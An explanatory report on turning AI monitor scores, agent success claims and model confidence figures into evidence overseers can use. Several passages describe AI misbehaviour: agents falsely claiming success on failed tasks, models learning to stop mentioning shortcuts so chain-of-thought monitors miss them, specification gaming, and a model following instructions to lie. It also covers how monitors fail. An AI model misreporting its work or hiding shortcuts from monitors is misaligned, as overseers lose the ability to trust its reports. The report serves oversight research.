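The likelihood ratio for a negative finding is calculated the same way as for a positive one. Suppose the police swab a suspect's hands for gunshot residue and find none. The likelihood ratio is the probability of finding none if he fired a gun, divided by the probability of finding none if he did not. If swabs taken within an hour find no residue on 40% of people who have fired a gun and 98% of people who have not, the ratio is 0.40 / 0.98, or about 0.4. The clean swab therefore lowers the odds that he fired by more than half.

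If the police wait a day and he has washed his hands, the swab might detect residue on only 5% of people who fired. The ratio becomes 0.95 / 0.98, or about 0.97, so the clean result is almost worthless. An expert could truthfully report "no residue found" in both cases. A clean result is evidence of absence only to the extent that the search would have found something if it were there, so the report has to include how likely the search was to find it.

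"Inconclusive" is harder still to interpret. In the fingerprint table, it described evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9,900. It can also describe a smudge with too little detail to compare, which has a likelihood ratio of about 1. A reader who treats both as "no evidence" ignores a strong finding in the first case.

A monitor may also fail to reach a verdict because its score falls between two thresholds, part of the log is missing, or it cannot assess that kind of task. The failure can itself be evidence of a problem. If logs are unreadable in 10% of runs with sabotage and 1% of harmless runs, because some agents interfere with the logging, an unreadable log multiplies the odds of sabotage by 10. A report should therefore replace "inconclusive" with the reason and, if the developer has measured it, how often that reason occurs in good and bad runs.

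### What a clean result from a monitor is worth

Suppose that 1% of an agent's runs contain a fault, and that a monitor catches 70% of the faults and raises a false alarm on 1% of sound runs. In 10,000 runs:

- 100 contain a fault, and the monitor flags 70 of them and misses 30;
- 9,900 are sound, and the monitor wrongly flags 99 of them and passes 9,801.

The monitor passes 9,831 runs, 30 of which contain a fault, so a run with a clean result has about a 0.3% chance of being faulty.

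The monitor has cut the risk to less than a third of what it was, but most of the reassurance comes from the low base rate. Even with no monitor at all, 99% of runs would have been sound. An overseer who reads only "no issues found" cannot separate the two, and may trust the same words just as much when the agent takes on harder work and makes more mistakes:

| Runs that contain a fault | Risk after a clean result if the monitor catches 70% | Risk after a clean result if the monitor catches 95% |
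|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 3.3% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 11.5% | 2.1% |

An overseer given only the 30% miss rate could mistake it for the chance that a clean run contains a fault, which is the same confusion as in the prosecutor's fallacy.

The calculation applies only to the kinds of fault the developer tested the monitor on. If the monitor cannot detect a certain kind of mistake, a clean result is equally likely whether or not the agent made that kind of mistake, so it is no evidence either way.

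The catch rate can also fall without anyone noticing. Some monitors look for plans to cheat in the reasoning that a model writes down as it works. If a developer penalises a model in training for taking shortcuts, and the penalty also applies to this written reasoning, the model could learn to stop mentioning shortcuts without taking fewer of them. The monitor would then miss a larger share of the shortcuts, but the model would seem to have improved because the monitor found fewer.

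After such training, a model's silence about shortcuts would be weaker evidence that it took none. If a monitor misses 10% of shortcuts and never raises a false alarm, a clean result divides the odds of a shortcut by ten. If it misses 40%, a clean result divides them by only 2.5. Developers need to measure the share of shortcuts the monitor catches again after each round of training, using a way of finding shortcuts that does not depend on the model's own account.

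### Agents that report success on failed tasks

An agent may also state outright that it has succeeded when it has not. Advani (2026) calls this *false success* in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*. In one example, an airline's customer service agent tells a customer that it has changed a reservation and refunded $686, but the database contains no record of either.

Advani examined 9,876 runs by eight models on simulated customer service tasks, where the final state of a database shows whether the agent did what it should have. The agents failed in 1,730 runs. They claimed success in 616 of these (36%), admitted failure or handed the customer to someone else in 753, and ended ambiguously in 361. The share of failed runs in which the agent falsely claimed success ranged from 13% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to 79% for Alibaba's reasoning model Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In its written reasoning,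 the Qwen model tended to argue that the action must have worked instead of checking whether it had.

Software sorted the closing messages by phrases such as "successfully" or "I cannot", and human readers agreed with its sorting on 91.5% of a sample of 200. A different test used the "success" or "fail" that coding agents recorded in a database when they finished, so it did not depend on wording. Of 1,879 failed runs with such a record, the agents had recorded 1,425 (76%) as "success". These agents used much older models, and Advani left out agent designs that always record "success", so the figure is a poor guide to what current agents do.

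An overseer needs to know the reverse probability, how often a claim of success is false. If all 8,146 successful customer service runs also ended with a claim of success, then an estimated 616 of 8,762 claims were false, or 7%. The failure rate across all runs was 17.5%, so a claim of success is evidence that the task is done, but it lowers the probability of failure by only a little over half.

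Developers often ask another AI model to judge whether an agent succeeded. Advani tested five such judges on about 300 of the customer service runs, using several sets of instructions, and scored each judge by how often it rated a false success as more suspicious than a real one. Guessing would score 50%, and no judge scored above 65%, even when given the full task specification.

Confident language was part of the problem. On a suspicion scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges scored failed runs 0.27 to 0.36 lower, on average, when the agent ended with a confident claim than when it admitted failure. This gap overstates the effect of the wording, since a judge is right to rate an admitted failure as a failure. In a preliminary test that better isolates the wording, Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure in a confident style, and the verdict changed in roughly 20% to 25% of cases.

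Removing the closing message did not make the judges reliable. The best of them, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, improved only from 58% to 64%. On the coding tasks, where the judges saw a list of the agent's actions and no closing message, the best score was 54%. There the judges tended to take a long series of actions as a sign of success, even if none had changed anything. Newer judges may do better, but a second model's agreement adds little if that model responds to the same surface signs as a human reader.

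A simple statistical classifier trained on runs with known outcomes did much better than the judges, scoring about 83% on new tasks. But it learned the vocabulary of its subject area, and its score fell below 70% when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse.

False claims made up only 3% of failures in tasks where the simulated customer could check the outcome, such as whether a phone was working again, compared with almost half in the airline and retail tasks. Advani warns that something else about the tasks could explain the difference, since they covered a single subject area and included only 15 false claims. Still, if the outcome is checked directly, nobody has to interpret the agent's language. For example, ordinary software could look up a refund in the payment database and print the result beside the agent's claim.

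### Rewriting "no issues found"

A better report of a clean result would say what the monitor looked for, how much it could see, how often it misses such faults and how much risk remains. With the figures from the earlier example, it might read:

> **The monitor flagged nothing in this run, which lowers the chance of a fault from about 1% to about 0.3%.** It checked the complete log for deleted files, altered tests and exposed passwords. In testing, it missed 30% of such faults. It did not check whether the program produces correct results.

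The last sentence may matter most, because an overseer could easily assume that "no issues" covers the program's results. The figures also have to change with the run. If the log stopped halfway, and faults are equally likely in either half, the monitor would catch only about 35% of them. The remaining risk would be about 0.7%, and the report should say that half the log is missing.

If the developer has not measured the miss rate, the report can still list what the monitor did and did not check. It should replace the probabilities with a statement that the miss rate for this kind of fault is unknown, so that the overseer can decide whether to read the log.

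## Making a model's stated confidence informative

An agent that reports "task completed" gives the overseer no idea how likely the work is to be wrong. Developers can have the model state its confidence, but a figure of 90% is useful only if someone knows how often the model is right when it gives that figure. On simple factual questions, recent models' confidence figures separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but the evidence for long tasks is much less encouraging.

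### Two models that are right equally often

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 60 right. Model A reports 60% confidence in every answer. Model B reports 90% confidence in 50 of its answers and gets 45 of them right. It reports 30% confidence in the other 50, which are its best guesses, and gets 15 of them right.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the claims prove true. *Discrimination* is how well stated confidence separates true claims from false ones. Both models are perfectly calibrated, but only Model B's confidence separates true claims from false ones at all. If an overseer has time to check 50 answers, Model A's figures give no reason to pick one answer over another, so the overseer will find about 20 of the 40 errors. With Model B, the overseer can check the answers marked 30% and find 35 errors.

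Researchers often measure calibration by sorting answers into groups with similar stated confidence. For each group, they calculate the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, then average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. This average, called the *expected calibration error*, is zero for both models. Model A's would be 0.30 if it stated 90% confidence in every answer.

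The usual measure of discrimination is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Confidence assigned at random gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Model A scores 0.5 and Model B scores 0.81.

The *Brier score* combines the two properties. For each answer, it takes the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It squares these differences and averages them, so lower scores are better:

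- Model A: 0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24
- Model B when it says 90%: 0.9 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.1 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.09
- Model B when it says 30%: 0.3 × (1 − 0.3)² + 0.7 × (0 − 0.3)² = 0.21
- Model B overall: the average of 0.09 and 0.21, which is 0.15

A model cannot improve its expected Brier score by exaggerating. If its true chance of being right is p and it says q, the expected score is

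p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is lowest when q equals p.

A single combined score can still mislead a developer. Suppose Model C gives the same answers as Model B but reports 99% where B reports 90%, and 80% where B reports 30%. Its Brier score is 0.28, worse than Model A's. But Model C ranks its answers as Model B does, so an overseer who uses it to choose what to check will also find 35 errors. A developer with enough records could correct Model C by replacing 99% with 90% and 80% with 30%. No such correction would help Model A, because it gives the same figure for right and wrong answers. Developers should therefore publish calibration and discrimination separately.

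### Why models learn to guess

Many tests of AI models award a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with a 10% chance of being right scores higher on average by guessing. In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) blame this kind of scoring for much of the overconfidence in current models, and add that training with right-or-wrong rewards also damages calibration.

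If a model loses a point for each wrong answer, guessing raises its expected score only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. But a model that learns when to answer may not learn to say how sure it is. It could present an answer it is 55% sure of in the same way as one it is 99% sure of.

### Four ways to get a figure

A developer can ask the model for its confidence along with the answer, ask it to judge the answer in a second pass, put the question to it several times and count how often the answers agree, or calculate a figure from the probabilities the model uses to generate text. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, compared the first three methods on 99 trivia questions. These are the AUROCs for the two models they tested:

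| Method | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Second pass, in which the model judges its own answer | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Agreement with three further answers | 0.77 | 0.79 |

The method that takes the least compute did well for both models. But DeepSeek Flash made only nine errors and Claude Sonnet 5 eight, so the small differences in the table may be due to chance.

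The second pass was sensitive to wording. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked for the model's confidence in two other ways. One prompt asked for the probability that the answer was correct, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the other asked for the probability that it was incorrect, which they subtracted from 100%. The figures changed by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, and between 4% and 9% of answers crossed an 80% threshold. A developer who holds back every answer below 80% would therefore release a different set of answers after rewording one question. Calibration tests apply only to the exact wording the developer tested.

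Estimates from a second pass can also be too low. DeepSeek Flash's estimates of its chance of being right averaged 78%, but it had answered 91% of the questions correctly.

Repeated sampling takes more compute, since the model has to answer every question several times, and it fails when the model makes the same mistake each time. All three further answers agreed with the original wrong answer for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight.

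The fourth method uses the model's *token probabilities*. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to each possible next token. In a multiple-choice test, a developer can compare the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D". Open-ended questions are harder because the probability of one answer may be split between different wordings, such as "1961" and "August 4, 1961". Hu and colleagues add that training a model on human preferences distorts these probabilities. Some companies also do not let customers see the probabilities.

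Whichever method developers use, they need a reliable answer key. Meyer and colleagues inspected every answer that software had marked wrong, and found that four of DeepSeek's and three of Claude's were right. One model had written "Hazell" where the key had "James Hazell". In another case, the key gave the wrong number of Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors. A right answer marked wrong looks like overconfidence, and when a model makes few real errors, a handful of these grading mistakes can change the result.

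### Confidence during long tasks

Trivia questions have short answers, but an agent may take hundreds of steps, and a mistake in one can spoil all the later ones. An overseer wants the agent's confidence to drop at the step where the agent makes the mistake.

In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) tested whether models report lower confidence when they make a mistake. Four open models solved mathematics problems and gave a confidence figure after every step. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, located the first mistake in each failed solution without seeing these figures. The models' average confidence at that step was between 95% and 99.9%. The AUROC for using confidence to tell sound steps from mistaken ones was between 0.50 and 0.56, where 0.50 is chance. Confidence fell by 10 points or more at about 9% of first errors for Meta's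 Llama model, and at fewer than 2% for the other three.

Theron then changed the stated confidence at the mistaken step and let the model continue. Models recovered and reached the right answer more often when he wrote 10% than when he wrote 95%, by 4 to 22 percentage points depending on the model. They could act on doubt that someone else supplied, even though they rarely expressed any themselves. But when Theron inserted the same doubt after a correct step, models often abandoned sound reasoning, and the share of problems they solved fell by as much as 23 points. An outside checker that raises too many false doubts could therefore do more harm than good.

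These were small models, with 7 to 15 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Frontier models may monitor themselves better. Until someone tests them the same way, an agent's log that reports 95% confidence at every step is weak evidence that every step is sound.

Training a model to reason at length before it answers does not seem to solve the problem. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compared how confident each step of a model's reasoning sounded with three estimates of the model's internal confidence. The first estimate used token probabilities, the second also used the model's internal activations, and the third relied on having the model write the step again ten times. Across seven open models, reasoning training did not bring the wording closer to the internal confidence.

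The three estimates also disagreed. On a set of very hard expert questions, Alibaba's QwQ-32B had an average confidence per step of 61%, 70% or 82%, depending on the method. The model got 11% of the final answers right. A chain of reasonable steps can still end in a wrong answer, so the low accuracy does not prove the estimates wrong. But a developer who printed one of these estimates beside the final answer would badly mislead the overseer.

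### What it costs to answer only when sure

A model with good discrimination could decline to answer whenever it was likely to be wrong. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that models' discrimination is too poor for this to work without making them much less useful. In their view, recent models make fewer factual errors mostly because the models have learned more facts, and have improved much less at distinguishing the questions they can answer correctly from those they can't.

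As evidence, Yona and colleagues reviewed published AUROCs, most of which fall between 0.70 and 0.85 for realistic factual questions. They also simulated a model that gets 25% of questions wrong when it answers them all, and whose confidence is almost perfectly calibrated, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model could cut its errors to 5% of all questions by declining to answer when its confidence was low, but it would then withhold 52% of its right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would withhold about 28%. The loss falls below 5% only when the AUROC reaches 0.95.

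Most of the published scores come from models as old as GPT-4. The two models that Meyer and colleagues tested scored around 0.95 when they stated their confidence directly, which would nearly remove the drawback. But the questions were easy, and the models made very few errors.

Harder questions give a better idea of what current models can do. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from October 2026, tests factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals. If the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the published results imply roughly the following:

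| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated model that answers everything | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Simulated model with errors cut to 5% | 36% | 5% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% |

The simulation and the benchmark used different questions, so the top and bottom halves of the table are only loosely comparable. Still, Gemini 4 Carbon got 59% of hard questions right while keeping its errors to 5%. If it could have answered about as many questions correctly as Claude Fable 5.1, it lost roughly one right answer in seven by declining to answer, far less than in the simulation. Measuring the true loss would require making Gemini answer the questions it declined.

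Models have also improved quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the benchmark, the best models scored slightly above zero, so they gave almost as many wrong answers as right ones. Gemini 4 Carbon now scores 54, even though Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest, at 4%, but this does not mean that 4% of its answers are wrong. A model that declined every question would score 0%.

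In its September 2026 system card, a report on a new model's abilities and risks, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 did. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. Yona and colleagues warn about such comparisons because a developer can change the number of errors just by making a model more or less willing to answer. They recommend plotting right answers against errors at every threshold. A model has better discrimination only if it gives more right answers at the same error rate.

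Benchmarks also leave out judgments that have no answer key. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 for biology research. The model was very capable at reviewing literature but "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty", and it overestimated the originality of small variations on existing work. An overseer who asks a model whether a research idea is new should not rely on confidence figures that were tested on trivia questions.

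### Faithful uncertainty

Yona and colleagues propose that models should keep answering but say how unsure they are. Suppose a model is well calibrated and 60% confident in each of 100 answers. If it declines to answer, it avoids 40 errors but withholds 60 right answers. Marking every answer as tentative gives the user those 60 right answers along with a warning.

Some researchers aim for *faithful uncertainty*, meaning that a model's wording should match its own internal confidence. They measure that confidence by repeated sampling, as Liu and Cohan did, and then estimate how sure the wording would sound to a reader. If 3 of 10 repeated answers contradict the answer "1961", the model's confidence in it is 70%, and a reply that sounds 95% sure is 25 points too confident. The faithfulness score is 1 minus the average gap, so this reply would score 0.75.

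Researchers give each level of confidence equal weight when averaging these scores, so that a model cannot do well just by sounding certain about easy questions. A model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence scores about 0.5. Yona and colleagues report that leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

This goal is attractive mainly because it looks achievable. To be faithful, a model only has to detect how much its own answers vary and put that into words, whereas removing every error would require it to identify which of its beliefs are false.

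In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) trained three small models to match their hedging to their uncertainty. They sampled ten answers to each question, measured how much the answers agreed, added a matching hedge from a fixed table, and trained the model on the result. Their best version raised the faithfulness score from about 0.52 to between 0.71 and 0.79. The largest of the three models lost 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the question set.

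A faithful answer can still mislead. In one example, the trained model was asked who directed *Two of Us* and replied that it was "unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director". In the table, "unlikely" stands for a confidence of 20% to 30%, so the model was tentatively suggesting Elsley, but most readers would think it was ruling him out. This misreading resembles the weak-evidence effect. The wording "My best guess is Bryan Elsley, but I am probably wrong" would avoid it.

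A model trained to hedge about a fact may also keep hedging after it learns the fact. Yona and colleagues add that a model might learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question mentions an obscure name, whether or not the model is uncertain.

### Faithfully confident and wrong

A model can match its wording to its confidence perfectly and still be wrong. Yona and colleagues call these errors "honest mistakes" and accept that only better knowledge can remove them. The unanimous errors that Meyer and colleagues found are examples. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, a faithful report of its confidence will be close to 100%.

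A faithful report of "I am 90% confident" would mean only that the model would give a compatible answer about nine times in ten, but the overseer wants to know how likely the answer is to be true. The two probabilities can be close, but only a comparison with known answers can show whether they are. Developers would therefore still have to measure calibration, although faithfulness would be a real improvement over models that sound certain while their answers vary.

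Some researchers think that models hold more information about truth than they express, and that better tools could extract it from their internal activations. Yona and colleagues are sceptical, partly because tools trained to detect true statements in one setting often fail in another. If the optimists are right, models could become much better at recognising their own errors, which would help overseers more than faithful wording would.

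Another objection is that people prefer decisive answers and find constant hedging irritating. Yona and colleagues reply that a model can flag one date or one line of code as uncertain without hedging everything else. These flags are also more useful to an overseer than a single confidence figure for a long piece of work, because they show which parts to check.

Sometimes the overseer also needs to know the alternatives. Hu and colleagues distinguish confidence in one answer from uncertainty across all the possible answers. One agent might be 45% sure that a memory leak crashed a server and 40% sure that a faulty disk did. Another might also be 45% sure of the memory leak, but with the remaining probability spread over twenty unlikely causes. The first agent's overseer should test the disk before doing anything else, but couldn't tell that from a report containing only "memory leak, 45%".

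### Rules about honesty and training to confess

Developers also set rules for how models should express uncertainty. Anthropic publishes a constitution that describes how its Claude models should behave. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic counts calibration as part of honesty when it tests whether a model follows the constitution. The model should express appropriate uncertainty and not guess when its confidence is low.

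Such a rule sets a goal but does not guarantee the behaviour. Mythos 5.1 became more likely to answer factual questions and made more errors as a result. Anthropic also found it less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often followed instructions from the business deploying it to lie when it assessed the harm as low. A company's instructions could therefore affect how confident an agent sounds, so the company should test the agent's confidence with the instructions it will use in deployment.

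In 2025, Manas Joglekar and colleagues trained models to confess when they had knowingly broken safety rules. The models learned to do so, but the training did not carry over to factual errors. Yona and colleagues, who discuss this work, think this is because a model cannot confess to a mistake it does not know it has made. Their explanation fits the result, although a different kind of training might have worked better.

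Confessions may therefore help more with deliberate shortcuts, such as skipping a required test, than with false beliefs. Suppose a model confesses to 80% of its shortcuts and 5% of its factual errors, and never confesses falsely. If it confesses nothing, the odds that it took a shortcut fall to a fifth of their previous value, while the odds that it made a factual error barely change. It would be a mistake for an overseer to take "I have no problems to report" as reassurance about both. The same limit applies to agents that report success on failed tasks, since some may believe they succeeded.

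### What readers make of a confident explanation

An informative figure doesn't help if the overseer never sees it or gives more weight to something else in the report. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test of how well people judge a model's answers from its explanations. The test used GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o, which their developers have long since replaced.

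In the first experiment, 122 people read questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The models' internal confidence, which the readers did not see, separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. The readers' estimates had an AUROC of only about 0.59 to 0.60. On the multiple-choice questions, the readers also greatly overestimated how often the models were right.

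In the second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the explanations for 179 other people. Readers trusted "I am sure" more than "I am somewhat sure", and "I am not sure" least. They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, but the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure".

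The researchers then kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In these cases, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating the model's right answers from its wrong ones. But on the multiple-choice questions, where readers also chose an answer, their choices did not become more accurate. Most readers lacked the expertise to find the right answer, even when they had reason to doubt the model's. When they rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

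Overseers may be in the same position if they cannot check the work themselves. A low confidence figure then helps only if they can act on it, such as by running a test or asking an expert. The results also suggest keeping the explanation beside a confidence figure short, because a longer one may add trust without adding information. Readers may respond differently to the latest models, which write more persuasively and are right more often.

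### Printing the record beside the figure

An overseer can interpret "95% sure" much more easily if the report also shows what happened on earlier occasions. Suppose a developer has the outcomes of 500 bug fixes by a coding agent. When the agent said 95% or more, 320 of 400 fixes worked. When it said less, 45 of 100 worked. The report could say:

> **The agent says it is at least 95% sure that this fix works.** When it has said this about similar fixes, 80% of them worked (320 of 400). When it was less sure, 45% worked (45 of 100).

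The agent is overconfident, but its stated confidence is still useful. Of all 500 fixes, 73% worked. Those given at least 95% confidence did only slightly better, at 80%, but those given less worked only 45% of the time. The lower-confidence fixes are the obvious ones to check first, because they make up a fifth of the total but include 55 of the 135 failures.

If overseers inspect only the fixes the agent doubts, they will miss many failures among the others, and the 80% in the record will be too high. The developer should therefore have people check a random sample of the confident fixes too. The record should also come from the same model, asked for its confidence in the same words. If the model or the wording changes, the old percentages may no longer apply, and the report should include that warning until the developer has collected new ones.

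## Turning a monitor's score into an alert people can use

A monitor's suspicion score, like an agent's stated confidence, needs a record of past results. That record is harder to build for a monitor because misbehaviour is rare, but it can show an overseer the few alerts that deserve immediate attention.

### What a score of 87 leaves out

Suppose a language model is used as a monitor and gives a run a suspicion score of 87 out of 100. The score is just the number the model produced when asked to rate the run, and a different monitor might give the same run 60. Without data on how often runs that score 87 turn out to be bad, the score can't be read as an 87% probability that the agent misbehaved. It isn't a likelihood ratio either, because nobody has compared how often bad runs and harmless runs score 87.

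The score is still useful if bad runs tend to score higher than harmless ones. A developer can then use past cases to work out how much weight to give each range of scores.

Some monitors use too few distinct scores for this to work well. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that if some harmless runs get the highest possible score, no threshold can bring the false alarm rate below the share of harmless runs that get it. If a monitor gives its top score of 100 to one in every 200 harmless runs, it will raise about 5,000 false alarms per million harmless runs, even with the threshold set at 100.

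### From scores to likelihood ratios

To convert a monitor's scores into likelihood ratios, a developer has the monitor score runs known to be bad and runs known to be harmless. The developer then divides the scale into bands and finds what share of each group falls into each band. The likelihood ratio for a band is its share of the bad runs divided by its share of the harmless runs.

Suppose an agent completes a million runs, of which 100 are bad, and tests of the monitor have given the shares in the second and third columns:

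| Score | Share of bad runs | Share of harmless runs | Likelihood ratio | Runs in the band | Bad runs among them | Chance that a run is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 to 100 | 40% | 0.01% | 4,000 | 140 | 40 | 29% |
| 80 to 94 | 50% | 0.99% | 51 | 9,949 | 50 | 0.5% |
| Below 80 | 10% | 99% | 0.1 | 989,911 | 10 | 0.001% |

The run that scored 87 has only a 0.5% chance of being bad, even though its score multiplies the odds by about 51.

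Many monitors report only whether a run's score reached a threshold. If this one flags every score of 80 or more, it has a sensitivity of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%, and 90 of its 10,089 alerts (0.9%) are real. The alerts give the same label, "flagged", to 140 runs with a 29% chance of being bad and 9,949 runs with a 0.5% chance. An overseer with time to read 400 alerts would find about 41 bad runs by starting with those 140, but only about 4 by choosing alerts at random.

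The alert can therefore name the band and give its meaning:

> **This run scored 97, in the top band.** A bad run is about 4,000 times as likely as a harmless one to score in this band. About 1 run in 10,000 is bad, so this one has about a 29% chance of being bad.

If the agent moves to similar work where 1 run in 1,000 is bad, the developer can keep the ratio and raise the probability to 80%.

### Finding the cases and checking the result

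Narrow bands preserve more of the score's information, but each contains fewer test cases, so a lower band may by chance have a higher ratio than the band above it. The *pool adjacent violators algorithm*, a standard procedure, merges neighbouring bands until the ratios never fall as the score rises. The top band needs a particularly large test, because only about one in 10,000 harmless runs reaches it.

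The developer should then score a fresh set of labelled runs, since bands chosen to fit one set will also fit its chance patterns. If the top band contained 30% of the fresh bad runs and 0.03% of the harmless ones, its ratio would be 1,000 instead of 4,000. The chance that an alert in this band is real would drop from 29% to 9%.

Developers can easily collect harmless runs from ordinary use, but bad runs are so rare that developers usually have to stage them, and staged sabotage may be easier to spot than real sabotage. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends continuing to check after deployment. People should review flagged cases to estimate false alarms, and a sample of unflagged cases to estimate misses. If they sample some groups more heavily than others, they must weight the results to match the actual mix of cases.

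In the example, suppose reviewers read all 140 alerts in the top band and a random 1,000 from the band below, and find 40 bad runs in the top band and 5 in the sample. Each run in the sample represents about ten in the lower band, so that band contains about 50 bad runs, and the top band contains about 44% of the bad runs that the monitor flagged. The raw counts would put the top band's share at 89%, because they include only the bad runs found in the sample of the lower band.

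Sampling helps much less with the 10 bad runs that scored below 80. They are mixed in with nearly 990,000 others, and a random sample of 1,000 would have only a 1% chance of including any of them. The estimate of the miss rate therefore has to come mostly from staged cases, even though these are imperfect.

### The log-likelihood-ratio cost

Forensic scientists also use software that turns measurements into likelihood ratios, for example to compare voices or fragments of glass. To test such a system, they run it on cases with known answers and often summarise the results with the *log-likelihood-ratio cost*, or Cllr:

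Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) where H₁ is true + average of log₂(1 + LR) where H₂ is true]

Here LR is the likelihood ratio the system gave in each case. A perfect system scores 0, and one that always reports a ratio of 1, and so provides no information, scores 1. The stronger a misleading result is, the larger its penalty. When H₂ is true, a ratio of 2 in favour of H₁ receives a penalty of 1.6, and a ratio of 100 receives a penalty of 6.7.

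If H₁ is the claim that a run is bad, the average penalty in the example is 0.36 for bad runs and 0.19 for harmless ones. Cllr is the mean of the two, 0.28. More than half of it comes from the 10% of bad runs that scored below 80, because their likelihood ratio of 0.1 wrongly supports the claim that they are harmless.

*An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science* (van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues, 2024) describes how to split Cllr into two parts. The tester applies the pool adjacent violators algorithm to the test results, which gives the best possible conversion without changing the order of the cases. The Cllr after this step is due to poor discrimination, and the amount by which it fell is due to poor calibration. Suppose the monitor's developer had overstated the value of a clean result by giving scores below 80 a ratio of 1 in 10,000 instead of about 1 in 10. Cllr would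 be 0.70, with 0.28 due to poor discrimination and 0.42 due to poor calibration. The developer could remove the 0.42 by correcting the conversion, without changing the monitor.

Van Lierop and colleagues found 136 publications on automated or partly automated systems, and 80 of them reported Cllr. Nearly all the papers on speaker recognition reported it, but none of those on DNA did. Values for speaker recognition alone ranged from 0.009 to 0.98. One system for comparing signatures scored 0.655, but only 0.021 of that was due to poor discrimination, so the system separated genuine signatures from forgeries almost perfectly but badly misstated the strength of its evidence.

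The test data can affect Cllr as much as the system does. In one study of face comparison, Cllr was 0.12 on the 2011 European proficiency test and 1.66 on the 2020 test, which is worse than the score of 1 for a system that provides no information. Van Lierop and colleagues hoped to establish what counts as a good Cllr, but concluded that they could not until researchers test their systems on shared datasets.

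Cllr has another weakness when used to evaluate monitors, because it gives bad and harmless cases equal weight, as if half of all runs were bad. If the developer in the example merged the two upper bands into a single "flagged" band with a ratio of 90, Cllr would rise only from 0.277 to 0.281, but the overseer could no longer tell a run with a 29% chance of being bad from one with a 0.5% chance. Forensic scientists can use a plot that extends Cllr to other prior odds. The developer of a monitor for rare events should publish such a plot, or the table of bands, alongside any Cllr.

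### Miss and false alarm rates on a benchmark

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors. It paired each of 1,505 examples of misbehaviour with a harmless response to the same or a closely related task. The examples covered safety violations (such as insecure code), answers swayed by a misleading hint, and *specification gaming*, in which a model exploits a loophole to appear successful.

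Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%, and monitors that missed less tended to raise more false alarms. Yang and colleagues also compared two sets of instructions. One asked only for a verdict, while the other also told the monitor to quote evidence for any misbehaviour it found. The last column gives the resulting likelihood ratio of a flag:

| Monitor | Instructions | Missed | False alarms | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
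|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Verdict only | 15% | 36% | 2.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Quote evidence | 7% | 58% | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | Verdict only | 36% | 32% | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | Quote evidence | 25% | 50% | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Verdict only | 17% | 41% | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Quote evidence | 13% | 53% | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict only | 30% | 39% | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | Quote evidence | 20% | 36% | 2.2 |

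All four monitors caught more misbehaviour when they had to quote evidence. For three of them, though, false alarms rose faster than catches, so a flag became a weaker sign of misbehaviour. Yet an overseer may well trust an alert more when it comes with a quotation.

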